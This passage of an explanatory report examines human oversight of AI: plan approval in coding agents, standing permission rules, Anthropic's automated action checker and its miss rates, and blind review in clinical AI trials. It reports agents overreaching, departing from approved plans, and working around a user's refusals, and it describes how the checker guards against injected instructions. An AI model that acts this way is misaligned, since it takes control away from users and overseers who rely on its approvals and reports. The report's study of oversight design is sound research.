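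| Cases from a checker | Actions the checker blocked or doubted | Whether to go ahead anyway | Everything the checker wrongly allowed |

### Approving a plan

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which the agent reads the code, lists the changes it proposes and waits for approval. Suppose again that a developer wants a routine that deletes customer records seven years after an account closes. If the plan includes the step "delete records seven years after the opening date", the developer can catch the mistake by reading one line, before any code exists. They couldn't catch it from the step "delete expired records", which omits the date from which the seven years are counted.

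Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single-action prompts, according to Anthropic. They evidently respond to plans more actively, but a rejection doesn't prove they found an error. A developer may prefer another software library, remember a new requirement or want to start with something smaller. A plan also contains more choices to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty.

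Interviews suggest that many people read plans quickly. Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners for *Waypoint*, six of whom skimmed plans, limited their reading time or let plans through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line, which is a reasonable way to divide the effort. Another skipped a section and found during deployment that reading it would have saved 30 minutes.

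Careful reading doesn't reveal every fault in a plan. One interviewee described a plan that couldn't work because of a network restriction documented only deep in another team's wiki. The interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request, not whether its proposal would work.

Agents also don't always follow the plans that people approve. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents often departed from their plans. Good plans helped the agents solve more problems, but agents did worse with a poor plan than with none. Yet several of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of the agent's work and used it to avoid reading code, which left the result unreviewed.

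*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested what helps people notice errors in plans. The 214 participants reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step, a second had to consider what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

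Identifying an assumption reduced over-reliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Adding the what-if question brought no further benefit and may have done harm. People still rated that question as more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to which form of review worked best.

Felder and colleagues built a tool that shows reviewers a plan's assumptions, the evidence for each, and the alternatives the agent rejected. Sixteen developers planned one feature with this tool and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the tool, more of their changes concerned what the software should do and how to test it. They also felt more in control, but took longer. The researchers didn't plant errors, so the comparison doesn't show whether developers caught more errors with the tool.

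The tool treats an assumption as accepted unless the developer rejects it, because developers asked to confirm many assumptions could start doing so by reflex. As a result, an assumption that the developer left alone may be one they never considered.

### Rules that mostly said "ask"

Standing rules let a person decide once, without the pressure of an agent waiting for an answer. Yan tested them in August 2026 in a simulation where people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 actions, in seven of which the agent overreached. The 113 participants were split into three groups. One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant.

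People in the remaining group wrote four rules before the simulated day began, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each, they chose whether the agent should act automatically, ask first or never act. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Approved every action | Decided what a model passed on | Wrote their own rules |
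| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% (97 of 245) |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The rule writers blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated screening, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

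The rules gave little protection because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "never" rules blocked 31 overreach actions and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 overreach actions triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. These approvals accounted for nine in ten of the overreach actions that went ahead.

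"Ask" can be a sensible choice when a category includes both useful and harmful actions. A rule against all deletion would have kept the agent from removing a duplicate itinerary, which was part of its task. But every action in the private information category was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" there, perhaps because they didn't know what the agent would request.

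People who had written rules approved much more when prompted, and the reason is less clear. Those who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts in it, so the remaining answers came from more permissive people. But this explains only a small part of the gap. Even counting the actions their rules blocked or allowed, 60.4% of overreach went ahead, compared with 40.3% among people asked to approve every action. Participants may have relaxed because they thought their rules already protected them, but Yan didn't test this.

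Before the simulation, participants had also answered questions about similar actions. Participants who had answered "never" later received a prompt for the matching action in 56 cases, and they approved it in 24. They may have been careless, or the details of the request may have persuaded them.

Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, but later recruited more people only for the group that wrote rules, which makes the comparison less secure. Among the 94 participants from the randomised phase, those who wrote rules blocked 25.0 points less overreach than those who approved every action. The later recruits therefore didn't create the gap, although only 16 of the 94 wrote rules.

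Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so an organisation that judged these designs by user satisfaction would not have noticed the weaker protection. Writing the rules took about half a minute on average. People who wrote rules spent slightly less time overall than people who approved every action. That difference could be due to chance, but the saving would grow if people kept the same rules for weeks.

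### How automated review works

Anthropic's auto mode sends only some of an agent's actions to its checker. Reading and searching files need no approval, and neither do edits in the project folder, which the developer can review and undo. The user's narrow allow rules still apply, but the program sets aside broad rules that would let almost any command bypass the checker.

The checker is a language model that reviews the remaining actions in two passes. The first is quick and errs toward blocking, and the second looks more carefully at whatever the first flagged. In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the first pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for both passes together. But adding the second pass also raised the share of real overreach missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of 52 cases from the company's own staff. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both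 passes together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

Anthropic has since changed the checker. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the changes by inserting attacks into records of real coding work. The changes cut the share of attacks the checker missed from 12% to 7%. These attacks were malicious, so the result may not apply to an agent that oversteps while trying to help.

The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so a reassuring description can't influence it. Anthropic also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, since they may contain malicious instructions.

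When the checker blocks an action, the program tells the agent to find a safer way. The agent can also ask the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is present. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, the user must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

This reduces the number of false alarms that reach the user. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. At the March rates, the checker would rightly block about 8 of every 10,000 actions and wrongly block about 40. If the program sent every block to the user, five out of six would be false alarms, and users might start approving blocked actions without checking them.

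Letting the agent try again has a drawback, because a refusal may not make clear what the user or the checker objected to. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests while debugging. The agent stopped asking and carried on in another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out the whole approach. For example, a user who doesn't want an agent to use their passwords needs to forbid more than opening one file.

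### When the checker passes a case to a person

In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven overreach actions and three harmless ones to participants, who approved nearly half of the overreach and let it go ahead. A checker that only refers actions to a person can't protect the user any better than that person's decisions do. Auto mode avoids part of this problem by blocking actions before asking the user.

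Yan's participants could have done so much better than Anthropic's coding testers because of plain wording, a short session or frequent overreach. The screening group partly tests the last explanation. If frequency mattered most, this group should have done best, because 70% of its prompts concerned overreach, compared with 39% for people who approved every action. It also spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but blocked no more. This is weak evidence against the frequency explanation, because overreach was common in both groups and people miss targets most often when they are very rare. The experiment can't test the other two explanations, because nobody in it saw raw commands or worked through a long session.

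In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request) doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history. Asking the user would be especially useful here, because the user knows what they meant. But when the checker mistakenly infers consent, it allows the action without asking.

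### Who answers for a miss?

When a checker wrongly allows an action, no person has approved that action, so responsibility has to rest on earlier decisions. Anthropic wrote the checker's standard rules and made auto mode the default. An administrator may have chosen the mode for a whole company. The user assigned the task and either chose auto mode or left it on.

Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes by hand. To do this, users have to recognise such a task before the agent starts, but an agent can turn a routine task into a dangerous one. In October 2026 the company announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans, a change that will affect users with less technical knowledge.

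A company can reasonably decide that an automated checker is safer than relying on employees to click "approve". It then needs to name someone to measure the checker's misses and respond to them. If it recorded the actions the checker allowed as approved by the user, it would be blaming the user for something they never saw.

### How developers divide their attention

Developers combine several kinds of oversight. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, which allowed multiple answers, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end and 50.5% set limits in advance. In addition, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring.

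The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed a year earlier rarely watched agents work. Most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. The two findings are compatible, because a developer can step in when something looks wrong without monitoring every step. Some interviewees looked for indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. When an agent went off course, one interviewee found it easier to stop it and start again with better instructions than to correct it midway.

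About 70% of the survey's respondents said they look more closely when the work is important or risky, and 31.8% said they relax once an agent has proved reliable. Both habits make sense if developers can tell in advance where the faults will be. Deadlines can override this judgment. One developer told Salerno and colleagues in an interview that with three hours to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything."

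Developers may also defer to the agent when they know least about the work. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit". Another interviewee gave the same request to two agents and felt safer when the answers agreed. Agreement is useful evidence if the agents tend to make different mistakes, but not if the developer's request misled them both.

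### Checking a long task

If an agent makes a mistake early in a long task, the user may have to trace it through the whole record and repeat much of the work. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found this pattern among eight participants. Six of them said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over the agent's screen. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm intermediate steps instead of only the final result.

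A simple calculation shows the tradeoff. Let *v* be the time one check takes, *r* the time needed to redo one step, and *e* the small chance that any step goes wrong. If a mistake spoils every step up to the next check, and the person checks every *k* steps, then

average cost per step ≈ *v*/*k* + *erk*/2.

The time spent checking and redoing steps is lowest when *k* = √(2*v* ÷ *er*). If a check takes 30 seconds, redoing a step takes a minute and 1% of steps go wrong, the person should check about every ten steps. If the error rate falls to 0.25%, they should check about every 20. The participants in *When Should Users Check?* likewise accepted fewer checks when the agent was more accurate. The calculation assumes that every check finds the mistake and that the agent can redo the work, so it doesn't apply to actions such as deleting a database that has no backup, which need a decision beforehand.

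The reviewer also needs a readable record. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's finished task as a structured workflow understood the steps and tools better than people who read a chat log. The workflow helped most clearly with errors visible in its structure. In one of the harder tasks, the agent read a list of existing reviews but didn't use it to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. A reviewer could see that the agent had read the list and wrongly assume it had done the filtering.

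Another approach is to have a model select the decisions a person should verify. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Each model received the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision and the evidence for it. With the raw record, even the best models found at least one correct piece of evidence in only 55% of sessions. When the researchers first grouped the record into requests, actions and responses, all eight models improved, and the best reached 61%.

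Longer records were harder, and long sessions are where a reviewer most needs help. Averaged across three of the models, the success rate with the raw record fell from 67% for the shortest third of sessions to 42% for the longest third.

Sun and colleagues also made 500 software changes that violated the documentation but still passed the existing tests. For example, a program that should count only exact matches as correct might instead accept answers with a similar meaning. A developer who relies on the tests would approve this change.

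The researchers then added their method to Codex for five research tasks. In one, an agent's apparent improvement came from training on data reserved for checking the results. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the added review and in none without it. Five selected cases can't show how often this would work, and the researchers didn't measure whether people make better decisions with the selected evidence. People who read only the selected decisions could also miss the others, much as the NHS readers missed more of the cancers that their AI hadn't marked.

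## Designs that obtain the reviewer's own judgment

People who approve an agent's plans or actions usually see its proposal before forming their own view, so they can't easily tell how much of their opinion came from it. An organisation can avoid this by getting a judgment from someone the draft hasn't influenced and comparing that judgment with the draft. Replacing a default with a blank field on a prescription form makes the prescriber choose a number, but gives them nothing to compare it with.

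The comparison shows which cases need a closer look. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, a doctor working alone is right in 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both will be right in 72 cases, only the AI in 18, only the doctor in 8 and neither in 2. If the doctor answers first, the two will disagree in at least 26 cases, including 8 of the AI's 10 mistakes. If the doctor sees the AI's answer first and adopts it in half of the cases where the two would have disagreed, the doctor will object to only 4 of those 8 mistakes.

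A disagreement doesn't show who is right, though. A doctor who always deferred to the AI would settle 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly and match the AI's 90% accuracy. To improve on the AI, the doctor has to settle more than 18 correctly. A design can therefore make reviewers more independent without making the final decisions more accurate.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients, with help from a specially instructed version of GPT-4. For each case they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps.

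One group pasted the case into the AI system and read its analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary resources such as medical reference sites and Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, which returned its own analysis and a table of agreements and disagreements. After reading these, they kept or revised their answers.

| Who answered | Average score |
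| --- | --- |
| Physicians with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The rise from 75% to 82% shows what the physicians who answered first gained from the AI and a second look at the case. Comparing their 82% with the 85% scored by physicians who saw the AI's analysis first tests whether the order matters, and it shows no benefit from answering first. The difference could be chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 against), and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most directly affect treatment, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

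Seeing a good answer first may simply be an efficient way to get a good score. The AI alone did much better than the unaided physicians, so those who relied on it would usually gain. The researchers didn't plant errors in the AI's analysis, so the trial can't show which order protects patients better when the AI is wrong. The AI sometimes misled physicians who answered first, whose scores on the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 of 146 cases after they saw its analysis and rose in 52.

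There is better evidence that the order affects how independently reviewers judge. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, describes a study in which physicians and members of the public deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgment. Having reviewers answer first also gives a hospital the record of first answers it needs to calculate the two reliance scores.

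This works only if people take the first answer seriously. The physicians in the trial apparently did, since their 75% was close to the median of 74% in an earlier study that used the same cases. In daily work, someone who knows that an AI's answer is coming might type anything to get past the first screen.

Answering first also takes time. Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis spent an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw it first, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds, or nearly 26 hours per 1,000 cases. The relative increase in time would be larger for a message or note, because a reviewer who writes the whole text first gets no use from the draft. A nurse could instead answer one important question before the draft appears,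 such as whether the patient needs to be seen today.

### When the AI follows the clinician

The physician's answers can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues had instructed the system to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, and they then checked a sample of 58 cases, half from each group. When the AI received the physician's answers along with the case, its list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's in 48% of cases. When it received only the case, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician in the other group in 3% of cases. The next steps overlapped completely in 52% of cases with the physician's answers and 24% without them.

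In the example with 100 cases, an AI that moves toward the doctor's answer will correct the doctor in fewer than 18 of them. The doctor may also take the AI's agreement as confirmation, even though the AI is partly repeating what the doctor told it. This could have lowered the scores of the physicians who answered first, so the trial wasn't a clean test of that design.

The problem looks fairly easy to fix. The software can send the model only the case, save its analysis, and then bring in the physician's answers for comparison. This takes none of the physician's time.

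### Making people stop and think

An easier approach is to interrupt people before they accept an answer, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, some had to click a button to see it, and some had to answer first and could then revise. Others saw the advice and an explanation immediately.

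| Choosing the ingredient with the most carbohydrates | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly across all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, but when the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people without AI. Their overall accuracy hardly changed. The published averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, so people seem to have rejected more good advice as well, though this drop could be due to chance. As a rough estimate, forcing would lower average accuracy by about four points if the same gains and losses applied to an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time. It could still be worthwhile if the AI's rare mistakes did far more harm than the extra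 rejections.

The three versions didn't differ detectably, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over making them wait 30 seconds. On the whole task, including the choice of substitute, only people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking showed a clear improvement from forcing on the questions the AI got wrong.

More recent work has tried questions about the content of a draft. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, the assumption question did best, but it reliably reduced over-reliance only when compared with the what-if question. None of the questions did reliably better than clicking "Proceed".

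In the adjusted analysis, the odds of judging a plan accurately were less than half as high with the assumption question as with no question, and people judged faulty plans more accurately than sound ones. Both results reverse the unadjusted figures. This could happen if the researchers had coded accurate answers as inaccurate, in which case the analysis would favour the assumption question. As published, the experiment doesn't establish that the question helps.

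These questions also come too late to obtain an independent judgment, because participants had already read the plan and the draft and rated whether both were ready to use. A model had also written the assumptions participants could choose from, although they could enter their own.

### The person drafts and the AI checks

An organisation can also have the person write the draft and the AI check it. The person then has to form a judgment first, and the AI's mistakes can affect the outcome only if the person changes something in response.

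Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested this in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, typed their notes into the electronic record as usual. For a random half of the 103 officers, GPT-4o analysed the notes in the background and displayed suggestions with a green, yellow or red signal. The officers could ignore the suggestions. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find a problem in a child who would otherwise "have just gone home". A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis.

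A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the visits without knowing which officers had used the AI. With the AI, the odds of a favourable rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool at the same company's clinics, reports 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

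However, patients didn't do detectably better. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and having a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI support and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

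The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves. Even much better decisions may therefore change few outcomes. Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths might require more than 100,000 patients.

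The check itself was cheap. The model cost about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

A good check achieves little if the person doesn't act on it. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 918. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 521 of those (716 minus 195), the officer must have followed the advice only partly or not at all.

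### Choosing among the AI's suggestions

Health workers in Nigeria changed their drafts often but not very selectively. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) asked 21 community health workers to write care plans for 660 patients at two clinics in Kano. The workers then read comments from a language model and revised their plans. A physician examined each patient separately and provided the actual treatment. The workers changed the prescriptions in 54% of the plans, and in 95% of cases they said the AI had helped them provide better care.

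The researchers judged each of the AI's suggestions by whether following it would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. The workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plans closer and 34% of those that would have moved them further away. That gives a *d′* of about 0.1, so the workers could barely tell the two kinds apart. They knew their plans wouldn't affect anyone's treatment, which may have made them less careful.

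In one case, the AI advised a worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment. The worker did the opposite, removing the test from the plan and keeping the malaria drug. The drug happened to be appropriate because the patient did test positive.

A checker also depends on what the person writes down. When the researchers gave the model the physician's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice about tests moved closer to the physician's decisions. It still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's, so incomplete notes were only part of the problem.

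### A second reviewer who hasn't seen the draft

An organisation can also get an independent judgment from a second person without changing the first reviewer's routine. For some cases, a second reviewer receives the patient's message and record without the draft, and writes down what they would do. Someone then compares this answer with the approved draft, and a third person settles any important difference.

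Researchers use a similar method when they need a reliable verdict. In the Kenyan trial, two physicians on the panel judged each possible treatment failure independently, without access to the AI's advice. They discussed any disagreement and called in a third physician if they couldn't resolve it.

The second reviewer's judgment is limited by the information they receive. For 59 of the Nigerian patients, academic physicians compared the health workers' plans from before and after the AI's comments, using only written notes and test results. Abaluck and colleagues report that the academics judged the share of plans with an error to be about 16 percentage points lower after the comments. The physicians who had examined the same patients put the reduction at less than 4 points, which could be due to chance.

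The academics had more training and may have recognised benefits that the other physicians missed, particularly in treating high blood pressure. But the examining physicians may have known things about the patients that weren't in the notes. The Kenyan panel also worked from written records, so its higher ratings could partly reflect better notes instead of better care.

The second reviewer needs the recording of the visit, or a few minutes with the patient, to notice what an AI-written note leaves out.

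The second reviewer also needs a narrow question, because two complete plans will nearly always differ somewhere. In Nigeria, 81% of the health workers' original plans included a prescription that the physician's plan lacked. Yet the physicians found errors of any kind in only 64% of the plans they rated, so at least some of these differences didn't matter. It would be more practical to ask the second reviewer only about the decisions that could cause serious harm, such as the dose or whether the patient can safely wait.

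Second reviewers should know that the software hides the draft by design. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) tested an AI that withheld its answer in some cases. Withholding answers undid part of the harm from wrong advice, but clinicians then missed more conditions than they did without any AI, possibly because they assumed the AI had found nothing.

### Reviewer hours for 1,000 drafts

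Suppose ordinary review takes two minutes per draft. In a blind review, the second reviewer needs six minutes to reach an answer and someone needs one minute to compare it with the draft. One comparison in five reveals a difference that takes a third person ten minutes to settle. The average time per blind review is then

6 + 1 + (0.2 × 10) = 9 minutes.

Suppose also that ordinary review leaves 20 faulty drafts among the 1,000, and that blind review catches 80% of the faulty drafts it covers. The team can identify 50 high-stakes drafts, which include 5 of the 20 faulty ones. These numbers are invented, but a team can replace them with its own.

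| Drafts that also get a blind review | Extra hours | Total hours | Remaining faults caught, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 33 | 0 of 20 |
| A random 50 | 7.5 | 41 | 0.8 of 20 |
| The 50 high-stakes drafts | 7.5 | 41 | 4 of 20 |
| The 50 high-stakes drafts and a random 50 of the rest | 15 | 48 | 4.6 of 20 |
| All 1,000 | 150 | 183 | 16 of 20 |

Reviewing everything blind catches the most faults, but a person has to work out every case from the beginning, so the drafts would save little or no labour. For the same 7.5 hours, reviewing the high-stakes drafts catches five times as many faults as reviewing a random 50, provided the team can tell which drafts are high-stakes.

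The random sample is mainly useful for measurement. Unlike a set of planted errors, it contains faults the system really made, but people have to establish which differences are faults. One sample of 50 drafts is too small to estimate the fault rate precisely. In this example, it would reveal no faults about 44% of the time, and that result would still be compatible with a true fault rate of nearly 6%. After 20 such samples, the team would have found about 16 faults in 1,000 drafts. It could then estimate that faults blind review can detect occur in about 0.9% to 2.6% of drafts.

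The second reviewers haven't seen the drafts, so comparing the ordinary reviewers' judgments with theirs also helps the team estimate how much the drafts influence the ordinary reviewers. This works only if the ordinary reviewers don't know which drafts the team will sample, since they may otherwise read those more carefully.

Reviewers must finish their blind review of a high-stakes case before the draft takes effect, but they can review the random sample later. The team should use the patients' messages, rather than the drafts, to identify high-stakes cases. If a patient mentions chest pain and the AI overlooks it, the draft may look like a routine reply about a repeat prescription.
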